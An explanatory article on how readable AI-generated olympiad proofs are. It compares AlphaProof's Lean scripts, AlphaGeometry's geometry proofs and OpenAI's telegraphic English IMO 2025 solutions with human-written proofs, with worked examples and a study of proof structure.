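# Readability and style of AI-generated olympiad proofs

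## What is an olympiad proof, and what does it mean for one to be readable?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition in which school students from more than a hundred countries write proofs for six hard problems. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved most of the problems in 2024 and 2025, and the companies published the proofs. One system wrote computer code, another wrote clipped English like a person's private notes, and another wrote prose that could go into a textbook. Readability here means how easily a person can follow such a proof, which is separate from whether the proof is correct.

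### The competition and its marking

Romania hosted the first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 1959, with seven countries taking part. Each country now sends up to six students under the age of 20. The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) prescribe two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours, an average of ninety minutes per problem. Contestants may not bring in books, calculators or computers. The answer to many problems is a number or a list of cases, but the right answer alone does not earn full marks. The IMO's *What is IMO?*, a short official outline, calls for complete proofs and justifications.

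Students receive a whole-number mark from 0 to 7 on each of the six problems, so the maximum total is 42. Before the contest, the Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme for every problem. After the contest, the leaders read their own students' scripts, and IMO officials called coordinators read them independently. Two coordinators then meet with a team's leaders to agree on the marks for one problem. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the official in charge of that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

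The official outline lists clarity, along with correctness and completeness, as a basis for the mark. The regulations have no rules about style. Their only requirements for presentation are that contestants use the official answer forms and write on one side of the paper, and contestants write in their own language. A teenager writes an olympiad proof by hand, under a time limit, for a few expert readers who already know the problem well and have a marking scheme.

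### Formal proofs and Lean

Olympiad contestants hand in natural-language proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose and symbols for a reader to check. A formal proof is written in a computer language so that a program can check every step. For olympiad proofs, the relevant language is Lean, which is also the name of the program that checks them. According to Lean's reference manual, Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013.

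People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that carry out one or many proof steps. *Tactic Proofs*, a chapter of the Lean manual, explains that Lean keeps a list of goals still to prove, each tactic changes that list, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. The tactics also build a proof term, which records the full argument in Lean's logic. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then accepts or rejects the proof term. Because the kernel checks this term, a bug in a tactic can cause nothing worse than a confusing error message. Most proofs also use mathlib, the main human-written and human-reviewed library of Lean mathematics, which contains both theorems and tactics.

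A person would seldom want to read the proof term. In the Lean forum thread *term mode version of simple tactic proof*, a beginner, rzeta0 (2025), asked for the proof term behind a two-step tactic proof that a number equal to 4 is greater than 1. The answer involved a substitution rule and two library facts about successors of natural numbers, and the beginner had expected something much simpler. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, added the example of the school identity (a + b)(a − b) = a² − b², which a one-word tactic proves. He named the theorem "dontlook" and put a scream next to the command that prints its proof term.

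According to the Lean manual, there is no technical reason to prefer one proof term to another for the same theorem, so an elegant proof and an ugly one are interchangeable in Lean. The kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. Lean's guidance on validating proofs treats this as a separate question from whether the proof is valid, and a person has to answer it.

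### One inequality in three versions

A small example shows how much the text of a proof can vary while the mathematics stays the same. The claim is that x² + y² ≥ 2xy for all real numbers x and y. A textbook might have this:

> *Proof.* The square of a real number is never negative, so (x − y)² ≥ 0. Expanding the left side gives x² − 2xy + y² ≥ 0. Adding 2xy to both sides gives x² + y² ≥ 2xy. Equality holds exactly when x = y.

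Someone working alone might write only this:

> Need LHS − RHS ≥ 0. It's a square. Done. Equal iff same.

And in Lean, with mathlib loaded, one line is enough:

```
example (x y : ℝ) : x^2 + y^2 ≥ 2*x*y := by nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

In the textbook version, every step follows from the one before by a rule that a school student knows, and the reader learns when the two sides are equal. But the first sentence introduces (x − y)² without explaining why anyone would begin with it.

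The notes have that missing piece. They begin with what the writer wanted, a difference that is never negative, and then record what the writer noticed about it, which is probably the order in which a person would find the proof. But the notes do not name the square or mention that squares of real numbers cannot be negative, and the only statement of x = y is the word "same". Some readers can fill those gaps in perhaps five seconds, but the notes give other readers nothing to check.

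Of the versions, the Lean line is the most exact about what it proves. Everything before `:= by` is the statement, and the symbol ℝ fixes x and y as real numbers. The rest is a single tactic, `nlinarith`, which proves inequalities. Imperial College London's course page *nlinarith* explains that the square brackets hold extra facts for the tactic to use. Here the extra fact, which serves as a hint, is a mathlib theorem that squares are nonnegative, applied to x − y. The tactic assumes that the claim is false, so that x² + y² < 2xy, and looks for a combination of the available facts that gives a contradiction. The hint makes this easy, because the assumption makes x² − 2xy + y² negative while the hint makes it at least zero. The reader sees the hint and the result, but not the steps between them.

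Lean proofs don't have to be so terse. The tutorial chapter *Basics* proves the same inequality at greater length. It first proves as a separate fact that a² − 2ab + b² is at least zero, because it equals (a − b)², and then calculates the conclusion line by line. It remarks that "the only cleverness" lies in finding that fact, and shortens the rest to a single tactic. The course text *Interactive Theorem Proving using Lean, Winter 2026/27* says that automation can turn a 20-line manual proof into one line, but warns that using it poorly obscures the proof script.

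Dvořák (2023) showed how much the hint matters in *Why does `nlinarith` succeed?*, a puzzle he put to other Lean users. Without a hint, `nlinarith` could not prove that x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0. Once he had rewritten the left side as (x − 3)², it succeeded at once. So the person supplied the idea and the tactic did the routine algebra, and a reader can often recover the idea from the hint.

### Checkable and understandable

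Dvořák's real question was about a case that worked. The tactic proved 2x² − 6x + 9 ≥ 0 with no help, and he could not see how. Nor could he predict its successes: it managed 20x² − 60x + 90 ≥ 0 and failed when he changed the 20 to 19, although that inequality is true as well. Mario Carneiro replied with the argument that Lean had found. Write q for 2x² − 6x + 9 and suppose that q is negative. Then consider the sum

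−81 + 18q − 4x⁴ + 4x²q − q².

If q is negative, no term of this sum is positive and the term −81 is negative, so the sum is negative. But substituting 2x² − 6x + 9 for q and expanding gives 0 for every x. This is a contradiction, so q is not negative.

Anyone can check this proof with a pencil in a few minutes, but hardly any readers will learn from it why 2x² − 6x + 9 is never negative or how to handle similar expressions. Another proof writes the expression as a sum of two squares, 2x² − 6x + 9 = x² + (x − 3)². It takes only a moment to check and teaches the reader a method.

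A proof is *checkable* if a competent reader can confirm its steps with reasonable effort. It is *understandable* if a reader can see from it why the result holds and reuse the idea. The sum of two squares is both, while the sum with q in it is checkable but, for most people, not understandable.

A fair practical test of whether a reader has understood a proof, and not only confirmed that it is correct, is whether they can reuse its idea. AMSI's *Links forward*, a page of school mathematics, starts from (x − y)² ≥ 0 and sets x = √a and y = √b to prove the well-known result that (a + b)/2 is at least √(ab) for positive a and b. It then uses this result to show that x² + 1/x² is at least 2. A reader who has grasped the trick can go on to prove that a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca without help, by adding (a − b)², (b − c)² and (c − a)² and noting that the total is not negative. Someone who had only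 confirmed that a Lean file compiles would have no particular reason to think of this.

A proof can also be understandable without being checkable. One example is the classical picture proof of the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. LibreTexts' *Arithmetic and Geometric Means* leads up to a pictorial proof with the numbers 3 and 4, whose arithmetic mean is 3.5 and whose geometric mean, √12, is about 3.464. In the classical picture, lengths a and b lie end to end to form the diameter of a semicircle, and a perpendicular rises from the point where they meet to the arc. The perpendicular has height √(ab), which can't exceed the radius, (a + b)/2. Most people see at once why the inequality is true and why equality requires a = b, since only then does the perpendicular stand at the centre. But the picture doesn't show why the height is √(ab), so a reader who doesn't know the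 relevant theorem about right-angled triangles can understand the idea of the proof but can't confirm it.

Olympiad problems are much longer than this, but the same distinction applies. In the first problem of IMO 2025, a solver must use n different lines to cover every point (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1. These points form a triangle, and a line is "sunny" if it is parallel to none of the triangle's three sides. The problem asks how many of the lines can be sunny when n is at least 3. *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025), a collection of human solutions, gives the answer as 0, 1 or 3, and its main step takes three sentences. The triangle has 3(n − 1) points on its edge, and a line that does not run along a side meets at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge points, which is too few when n is 4 or more.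 So some line runs along a side and is not sunny, and removing it with the points it covers leaves the same problem for n − 1. The solver repeats this until n = 3 and checks the few remaining cases.

Chen then remarks that the notion of a sunny line hardly matters. The argument finds every way of covering the triangle, and the number of sunny lines is whatever it is at n = 3. The proof would be just as correct without this remark, and no marking scheme would require it, but a reader could use it to answer the same question for some other property of lines.

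Both qualities depend on the reader. Chen says that his notes are terser and more advanced than the organisers' solutions, and that he uses standard theory even where beginners do not know it. His solution to the third problem relies on the fact that 2 divides 5ⁿ − 1 two more times than it divides n, which he gives as well known, without proof. An experienced contestant can read on, but a good mathematics student who has never trained for olympiads may have to prove this fact before they can check the solution. Similarly, only a reader who knows mathlib's names will see that `sq_nonneg (x - y)` in the Lean line is the whole idea of the proof.

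### The AI proofs

The systems that wrote English proofs are language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. A language model can produce working text, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely.

AlphaProof's Lean proofs date from July 2024. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, another DeepMind system, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points on that year's IMO, a silver-medal score one point below gold (Marcus and Davis, 2025, *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*). Both sets of English proofs date from July 2025, when an unnamed OpenAI model and DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35, the gold threshold, with full marks on the first five problems and no points on the sixth.

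## Why are AlphaProof's formal proofs hard to read?

AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 of IMO 2024, and DeepMind published the Lean scripts. Even people who write Lean every day found them hard to read. Some of the difficulty comes from Lean, whose tactics hide steps in human-written proofs too. The rest comes from how AlphaProof searches for proofs and, on Problem 6, from the argument it found.

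### How AlphaProof finds a proof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In AlphaProof, the list of goals still to prove corresponds to the position on the board, and a tactic corresponds to a move. A neural network proposes tactics, Lean runs them, and each tactic either fails with an error or leaves a new list of goals. The search continues from the lists that look most promising. The proof is complete when a list is empty and the kernel accepts the proof term.

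AlphaProof's network started as a language model and then learned to prove statements largely by trial and error. Google DeepMind's announcement *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how a version of its Gemini model translated about a million informal problems into formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. AlphaProof then trained on every proof that Lean verified, which made it more likely to find similar proofs. A Nature Asia press release for the paper (2025) puts the number of formal statements at 80 million. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, generating variants of the problem it was working on and learning from those it could prove or disprove. It needed up to three days for a problem.

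This training does not reward AlphaProof for making proofs readable. The kernel checks only the proof term, so a proof counts as a success even if its script has odd names, missing spaces or pointless steps.

Wieser (2024) announced the proofs on the Lean Zulip forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Within two hours, Adam Topaz asked whether training should give extra reward for shorter proofs. Jason Gross pointed out the next day that a system could learn to shorten proofs without human help, but would need human proofs to learn what people find idiomatic and understandable. Shortness is also a poor substitute for readability, as the one-line `nlinarith` proof of x² + y² ≥ 2xy showed. Penalizing the number of tactics would favor proofs that do more in each tactic.

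### The script for Problem 2

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every n from some point on. For a = 2 and b = 1, the greatest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1 forever, so this pair fails. The only pair that works is a = b = 1.

A person would probably begin the proof with "Consider remainders on division by ab + 1." Since ab + 1 has no factor in common with a or b, there are arbitrarily large n for which aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1. For such an n, multiplying aⁿ⁻¹ + b by a gives aⁿ + ab, which leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, namely 0. So ab + 1 divides aⁿ⁻¹ + b, and by symmetry it divides bⁿ⁻¹ + a. If the greatest common divisor is eventually constant, with value g, then ab + 1 divides g. But aⁿ + b leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so ab + 1 must also divide b + 1.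 This forces a = 1, and by symmetry b = 1.

Floris van Doorn, a mathematician and experienced Lean user, reported in Wieser's thread that AlphaProof's script instead starts with an induction on the number 12, which it writes as `(10)+2`. Induction proves a claim about every whole number n by proving it for 0, the base case, and then showing that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1, the induction step. The claim that (1, 1) is the only pair has nothing to do with the number 12.

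The following toy proof puts the same frame around a much simpler fact, that x² ≥ 0 for every real number x:

```
example (x : ℝ) : x^2 ≥ 0 := by
  induction (10)+2
  · exact sq_nonneg x
  · assumption
```

The `induction` line makes Lean replace every `(10)+2` (that is, 12) in the claim with a general number. The claim contains no `(10)+2`, so the base case is the original claim, and the induction step is "if x² ≥ 0, then x² ≥ 0".

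The next line proves the base case with mathlib's theorem that squares are nonnegative. AlphaProof puts the whole solution of Problem 2 at this point in its script.

In the last line, which handles the induction step, the goal is identical to the induction hypothesis. The tactic `assumption`, which closes any goal identical to an available fact, would have worked. AlphaProof used `congr 26` instead. The `congr` tactic usually breaks an equation into equations between its parts, and the 26 limits how many layers deep it may go. It probably succeeds here because it also tries the available facts.

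The proof would still be complete without the `induction` line and the last line, but someone reading the script for the first time can't know that. Mathematicians usually take an induction as a sign of what kind of argument is coming, so a reader who sees one at the top of the script will look for a quantity that grows from step to step, which this script doesn't have.

Van Doorn called the proofs "incredibly ugly", though he was also amazed that a system taking such steps had solved the problems at all. He copied out some smaller pieces of the scripts, including this one:

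```
useλy . x=>y.rec λS p=>?_
```

In English this would be something like "Suppose y, and let S and p be the two things that y gives us." The tactic `use` supplies Lean with an object, here a function introduced by the symbol λ. The expression `y.rec` takes y apart and names its components S and p. The `?_` at the end leaves a gap for later tactics to fill. A person would normally choose names that recall what the objects are, such as `hdiv` for the fact that one number divides another, but the letters y, x, S and p don't help the reader remember what they stand for. Van Doorn could not work out what the dot did. Wieser, who had worked on AlphaProof, replied that he had recently asked the forum the same question.

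Another piece is `u<|@@↑(( (-a )))`, which means u(−a). The sign `<|` applies the function u to whatever follows. The arrow normally converts one kind of number into another, but a is already the right kind, a rational number, so the arrow has no effect. The sign `@` normally makes hidden arguments visible, but van Doorn noted that neither `@` has any effect here. A reader therefore has to decode seven or eight symbols to find out that nearly all of them can be ignored.

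Some of these problems are easy to fix. Dvořák asked in the thread for a version with normal spacing and symbols, and Wieser suggested running the scripts through Lean's formatter. But a formatter would not remove an induction on 12 or put the steps in a better order.

The order of steps also makes the proofs hard to read. Jireh Loreaux noticed that the scripts often use `suffices`, a tactic for stating something that would be enough to prove the goal. Kevin Lacker guessed that the system leaves its tactics in the order it found them, whereas a person would rearrange them so that each step leads to the next. The proof for Problem 2 has a similar ordering on a larger scale. It first shows that if ab + 1 divides g, then a = b = 1, and only afterwards shows that ab + 1 does divide g. This is valid, but the reader has to follow the consequences of a condition before learning that it holds.

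Loreaux was also impressed by how much AlphaProof did in a single tactic. Some of its calls to `nlinarith` include several facts as hints, with small proofs of some of those facts inside the brackets. These are harder to follow than the single hint `sq_nonneg (x - y)` in the earlier example.

The scripts on DeepMind's pages include English explanations alongside the code. Wieser told the forum that the Lean experts credited in the announcement, not AlphaProof, had added them to help the public understand the proofs. One of those experts, who posts as llllvvuu, said the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise."

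The syntax of this proof is strange, but the mathematics is quite ordinary. It uses the number ab + 1, as a person would. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, called the solution reasonably human-like. A patient Lean user could clean up the script without needing a better idea.

Several people in the thread tried to explain the pointless steps. Lacker compared them to the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which would play at random in a winning position because a win by one point was as good as a win by twenty. Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems for IMO 2024, noted that language models sometimes give better answers if they first produce extra text, even if it is meaningless. He suggested that AlphaProof might have learned to insert harmless steps where it needed more computation. Kim Morrison, a mathematician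 and Lean developer, thought the syntax suggested a system that had learned more from playing against Lean than from human proofs.

Lacker's explanation requires the fewest assumptions, since a pointless step does not invalidate a proof. If Myers's explanation is right, pointless steps should cluster just before difficult ones. It should be possible to check this in the scripts, but nobody in the thread did.

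### Problem 6 and the long case analysis

Cleaning up the script would help much less with Problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the statement in English. A function f takes rational numbers to rational numbers, and for every choice of x and y at least one of two equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

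Contestants must find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for such a function. The answer is 2. The Lean version of the condition is almost the same as the English one:

```
f (x + f y) = f x + y ∨ f (f x + y) = x + f y
```

The sign ∨ means "or", and Lean omits some of the brackets. People wrote this line when they translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a reader who has never seen Lean can follow it. The translators left the answer blank, as Wieser confirmed in the thread, so AlphaProof had to find the 2 as well as the proof.

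According to Epoch AI, a human solver builds up general facts about f until the result follows, and a natural first step is to show that f never takes the same value twice. This takes only a few lines. If y = x, both equations become f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x), so this holds for every x. Now suppose f(a) = f(b), and put x = a and y = b in the original condition. If the first equation holds, then f(a + f(b)) = f(a) + b. Since f(b) = f(a), the left side is f(a + f(a)), which equals a + f(a), so a = b. The second equation gives a = b in the same way.

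A reader can use the fact about f in the rest of the problem. Setting y = x so that the two alternatives merge is also a trick they can use in other problems with an "or" in them.

AlphaProof repeatedly applied the given condition to particular expressions instead of building up facts of this kind. Because the condition is an "or", the number of cases grew. Epoch describes the result as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis that nobody would want to read, and calls AlphaProof's approach "surprisingly uninteresting". Epoch found that none of the seven solutions to Problem 6 in the IMO's guide for markers looked like AlphaProof's.

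Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, was much more impressed. He and Myers had marked the program's four submitted solutions for Google DeepMind and given them all full marks. In DeepMind's announcement, he says the program's ability to find "a non-obvious construction like this" was well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art.

The announcement does not identify the construction. One candidate is the example that Problem 6 requires, because a full solution must also exhibit a function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two values. Such a function is hard to find but can be checked in a few minutes. One that works is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. For this function, f(r) + f(−r) is 0 if r is a whole number and −2 if it is not. The function also satisfies the problem's condition. Substituting it into the first equation and simplifying gives ⌊x − y⌋ +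 ⌊y⌋ = ⌊x⌋, which is true whenever the fractional part of x is at least that of y. Otherwise, the second equation holds by symmetry.

Gowers and Epoch may therefore both be right, since they were judging different things. A search can find a clever object and still produce a tedious argument around it. Epoch was mainly interested in what the solution implied about future systems, and suspected that this way of reasoning would make no progress on most interesting problems. Whether or not that is right, the case analysis would still be long and tedious if it were written in excellent English. A reader could confirm each case without understanding why the answer is 2.

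### What AlphaGeometry did differently

AlphaGeometry 2, the other DeepMind system at IMO 2024, also wrote formal proofs, in a language DeepMind devised for plane geometry. DeepMind designed the system's proofs for people to read, as lists of steps that each state a relation between named points, such as two equal angles or two similar triangles.

AlphaGeometry took 19 seconds to prove Problem 4. The problem concerns a triangle ABC with an inscribed circle centred at I, and the task is to prove that two angles add up to 180°. L is the midpoint of AB, and Y is a point on BC chosen so that a second line, through Y and parallel to AB, also touches the circle. AlphaGeometry added a new point E on the line BI so that the angle AEB is a right angle. According to Google DeepMind, E makes the midpoint L useful and creates many pairs of similar triangles, including ABE and YBI.

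A reader who knows school geometry can see what DeepMind means. Because AEB is a right angle, L is equally far from A, B and E. The line BI halves the angle at B, so triangles ABE and YBI have equal angles there. The line YI halves the angle between BC and the line through Y parallel to AB. Because of the parallel lines, the full angles at B and Y add up to 180° and their halves to 90°, so the angle at I is a right angle, like the one at E. The triangles are therefore similar. The only inventive step is the choice of E, which a reader can find at once because E is a new point in the diagram.

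A machine proof can therefore be fully formal and still make sense to a person. But this is easier to achieve with AlphaGeometry than with AlphaProof, because plane geometry needs only a small set of rules, and most of them correspond to steps a student would write anyway. AlphaProof uses Lean, which has to cover all of mathematics, and a single Lean tactic such as `nlinarith` can replace a page of algebra.

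### How much of the difficulty comes from Lean?

AlphaProof's proofs can be compared with human proofs of the same problems in Lean. Myers wrote Lean proofs of Problems 1, 2 and 6 and submitted them to mathlib, whose reviewers expect reasonably clean and idiomatic code. He followed the official written solutions, except on Problem 2, where he used a simpler one from the marking scheme. His proofs show that Lean doesn't require inductions on 12. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Myers already had a good solution to each problem when he started, while AlphaProof had to find one.

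Three scripts are also too few to say much about machine-written Lean in general. In the single-author preprint *Studying proof data with proof theory* (October 2026), Aryal measured tens of thousands of proofs by later systems, though none by AlphaProof. Most come from OpenAI's public library of formal mathematics. Aryal picked 96 of its 524 projects at random and compared them with mathlib and with two human research projects, one on Carleson's theorem and one on turning a sphere inside out. Van Doorn, who found AlphaProof's scripts ugly, is a co-author of both human projects. Aryal designed the study but had an AI coding agent write all the code.

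Aryal first compared the scripts as text, across all 524 projects. To a simple language model trained on mathlib, OpenAI's scripts were less predictable than mathlib's own, and 76% of the gap came from the names of lemmas, assumptions and definitions. The figures below come from proof terms, where names and spacing have no effect. His main tool is the logician's notion of a cut, an intermediate claim that a writer states, proves and then uses. He illustrates it with a small theorem: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. With more telling names than Aryal's, the proof has two lines:

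```
have hac : a ≤ c := Nat.le_trans hab hbc
exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hac
```

Here hab and hbc are the two assumptions. The first line proves the intermediate claim that a ≤ c and names it hac. The second uses hac to reach the conclusion. Removing the cut means putting the proof of hac directly into the place where the second line uses it:

```
exact Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hab hbc)
```

This can be done with every cut in any proof, so each proof has a version without cuts. Aryal compares the sizes of the two versions by counting the steps in the proof term. He defines the cut compression of a proof as

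log₂(size without cuts ÷ size as written).

A value of 1 means that the intermediate claims halve the size of the proof, and a negative value means that the proof would be smaller without them. A claim saves space by avoiding repetition, so it can help only if the proof uses it more than once. A claim that takes s steps to prove and is used u times saves space when (u − 1)s is greater than u + 1. If a claim takes ten steps to prove and is used three times, the left side is 20 and the right side is 4, so it saves space. The example uses the claim hac only once, so the left side is 0 and the claim makes the proof slightly larger.

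| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem (median over projects) | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Proofs that are larger with their intermediate claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Realised compression, all proofs | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Realised compression, proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

In OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in mathlib. A typical superfluous claim is an equation that an arithmetic tactic proves and the proof uses once.

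This figure is based on a count of steps, which can't show whether surplus claims are clutter or helpful signposting. The claim hac adds to the size of Aryal's example, but "a ≤ c" is exactly what a teacher would write on the board. In mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used only once, and Aryal says that such claims organise a proof without shortening it. The excess is also small. Aryal's averages imply that OpenAI's proofs are about 5% larger than they would be with the best selection of their own claims, compared with about 1% for mathlib.

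Realised compression measures the opposite fault, a failure to reuse work. If a proof needs the same reasoning in several places, the writer can prove it once, name it and refer back to it. Aryal removed all the cuts from each proof, looked for repeated pieces and calculated how much space naming them would save. He found that the writer's own claims achieve 31% of this saving in OpenAI's library and 73% in mathlib.

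This result affects readers more directly, because they have to recognize a repeated argument each time they meet it. But it probably understates how much a good human writer reuses arguments. Aryal's program counts two pieces as repeated only if they are identical, so it misses the reuse that comes from a mathematician's lemma, which is usually a general statement that applies to several different cases.

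Some of the gap comes from Lean's automation. When a tactic does a calculation, it adds a justification to the proof term that is often long and repetitive. The sum that `nlinarith` found for 2x² − 6x + 9 is an example. No writer can name the repeated pieces inside such a justification. OpenAI's system calls these tactics in 21% of its proofs, and mathlib's contributors in 4%. Among proofs that call no automation, OpenAI's share rises to 55% and mathlib's to 86%, so a smaller gap remains.

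Aryal also attributes most of the extra length of OpenAI's proofs to automation. If one picks a project at random from each library, OpenAI's has the longer proofs 87% of the time (50% would mean no difference). For proofs without automation, the figure falls to 73%. The surplus of intermediate claims, however, is as large without automation as with it.

The proofs from the human research projects are about as long as OpenAI's and leave about as many assumptions unused. People wrote them to reach one particular result, as OpenAI's system did, whereas mathlib's reviewers shorten and rewrite contributions before accepting them. Much of the untidiness in OpenAI's proofs may therefore come from a lack of revision rather than from machine authorship. Only the surplus of intermediate claims and the lack of reuse distinguish OpenAI's proofs from the human projects as well as from mathlib. The size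 of that difference is uncertain because the comparison includes only two human projects.

The sample closest to AlphaProof's work is a set of IMO 2025 solutions by Aristotle, Harmonic's system. The solutions' realised compression is 33%, close to that of OpenAI's library, and 55% of the proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them. However, two-thirds of the theorems no longer compiled under the version of Lean that Aryal used, and the 29 proofs he could measure were too few for a statistical test.

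## What is unusual about the English of OpenAI's 2025 solutions?

Alexander Wei of OpenAI posted the model's proofs of Problems 1 to 5 in a public repository, "openai-imo-2025-proofs", and apologised for their "distinct style". The proofs are in English, so readers don't need to know Lean, but few contestants would hand in proofs written this way. Many sentences lack an article, a verb or a subject, and the proofs include remarks that a person would make only to themselves.

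In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes Wei as saying that the model worked within the contestants' time limits, from the official problem statements, and without tools or internet access. OpenAI had former IMO medallists mark the proofs rather than submitting them to the IMO, as Wei explained in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Three of them marked each proof, and all agreed that it was correct.

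Wei's two colleagues on the project, Noam Brown and Sheryl Hsu, said in the same interview that they could not have marked the proofs themselves. Brown has a degree in mathematics but no competition training. Some of the difficulty of reading the proofs therefore comes from the mathematics and would remain in any style.

### One step of Problem 3

Problem 3 is about functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers and satisfy one condition for every a and b:

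f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾.

Contestants must find the smallest constant c for which f(n) ≤ cn always holds, and the answer is 4. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) outlines Chen's solution, which first sets a = b = n in the condition to show that f(n) divides nⁿ. The proof then splits into two cases: either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, every value of f is a power of 2, and the rest of the proof works out how large that power can be. OpenAI's model took the same approach with small variations.

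A textbook might give the step about powers of 2 like this:

> Suppose that f is not the identity and that an odd prime r divides f(n) for some n. Put a = n and b = r in the given condition. Then f(n), and therefore r, divides rⁿ − f(r)ᶠ⁽ⁿ⁾. By the previous step f(r) = 1, so r divides rⁿ − 1. But r also divides rⁿ, so r divides 1, which is impossible. Hence f(n) has no odd prime factor and is a power of 2.

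Epoch AI reproduces OpenAI's version of this step. The argument is the same, but nearly every line of it differs from the textbook in some way:

| Feature | Phrase in the proof | What a textbook would have |
|---|---|---|
| Missing article | "f(n) is power of 2 always" | f(n) is always a power of 2 |
| Missing verb | "difference -1 mod r, impossible" | the difference leaves remainder −1 on division by r, which is impossible |
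| Missing subject | "So cannot." | So no odd prime can divide f(n). |
| Goal stated as an instruction | "First, show no odd prime can divide any value." | We first show that no value of f has an odd prime factor. |
| Ad hoc notation | "Obs O", "P_f(n,r)" | the first observation; the condition with a = n and b = r |
| Check left in the text | "(r odd)" | since r is an odd prime, the previous step applies |
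| Self-reassurance | "So indeed:" | Hence |

Someone who has read the proof from the start can decode most of this easily. A reader who opens the file at this step has to look back for the meaning of "Obs O". The bracketed "(r odd)" doesn't fully explain why f(r) = 1, because being odd is not enough. The value follows from the earlier result about odd primes, which the line does not mention.

The word "need" is confusing for a different reason. After substituting f(r) = 1 into the condition, the proof continues with "So need" and the claim that r divides rⁿ − 1. In mathematical notes, "need" normally introduces something the writer is about to prove. Here the claim follows from the assumption, and the writer is about to refute it. An experienced reader will realize this within a line, but a student might look for a proof of the false claim.

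The proof also uses "Obs O" to conclude that r divides n, and then never uses this fact. The fact is true, so including it causes no error, but a careful reader will wonder where it is needed. AlphaProof's induction on 12 puzzled readers in the same way on a much larger scale.

The clipped version is no shorter than the textbook one because it includes the leftover step, the stated goal and a conclusion in two forms. Both are about seventy words long, counting each formula as one word.

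Some readers nevertheless liked the style. They found the proofs concise and compared them to what a person writes when only the content matters, or to a contestant's own notes. A commenter under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a forum post about the AI companies' conduct at the 2025 olympiad, called the style weird but "still basically natural mathematical language". Epoch AI found the phrasing "oddly telegraphic" and the logic "perfectly human-like". This step supports their view. A competent reader can confirm it in a minute or two, and the idea (try a prime that divides f(n)) is as clear as in the textbook version. The opening instruction to show that no odd prime can divide any value even helps, because the reader then knows where the argument is going.

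The defence is weaker for whole proofs, because they are often long even though their sentences are concise. Wei told Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), that some run to between five and ten pages. He was proud of this, because many models of the time could not stay coherent over five pages. But the small effort of decoding the text adds up for a reader over ten pages.

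### Problems 1, 4 and 5

Problem 1 is about sunny lines covering a triangle of points. Another commenter in the coordinator's thread thought OpenAI's solution "very human" because it took the approach he had taken and would expect from most solvers. Like Chen's solution, it removes a line along a side of the triangle and repeats until n = 3.

Epoch AI noticed that the model carried out this plan in a less human way. Chen needs one sentence to say that removing a side leaves the same problem for n − 1, while OpenAI's model and Gemini Deep Think both used paragraphs of algebra. The algebra goes roughly as follows. If the line runs along the side where a = 1, the remaining points have a ≥ 2. Writing a′ for a − 1 turns the condition a + b ≤ n + 1 into a′ + b ≤ n, which describes the triangle for n − 1. Moving every point one unit to the left does not change the direction of any line, so the sunny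 lines stay sunny. The writer then has to deal with the other two sides.

A person looking at a drawing sees all this at once. Epoch suspects that language models lack anything like human spatial intuition and have to reason with symbols instead. That may be so, but a model that had learned to satisfy a strict marker might also write out the algebra, because a picture leaves some of the reasoning for the marker to fill in.

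Problem 4 concerns sequences in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. The natural solution splits into a fair number of cases, and according to Epoch the model followed it. The commenter who liked the Problem 1 solution thought this proof was valid but said it "spends a lot of time talking its way around in circles". In Problem 5, two players take turns choosing numbers, one with a limit on the sum and the other with a limit on the sum of squares. Epoch describes the model's solution as the straightforward one that people also find.

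Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, compared the style to an informal talk by a mathematician who isn't very good at giving them and keeps muttering reassurances. Hesitations and repetitions in a talk take up a few seconds of the audience's time, but a reader has to check a repeated sentence against what came before, because they can't tell in advance that it is a repetition.

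### Problem 2 in coordinates
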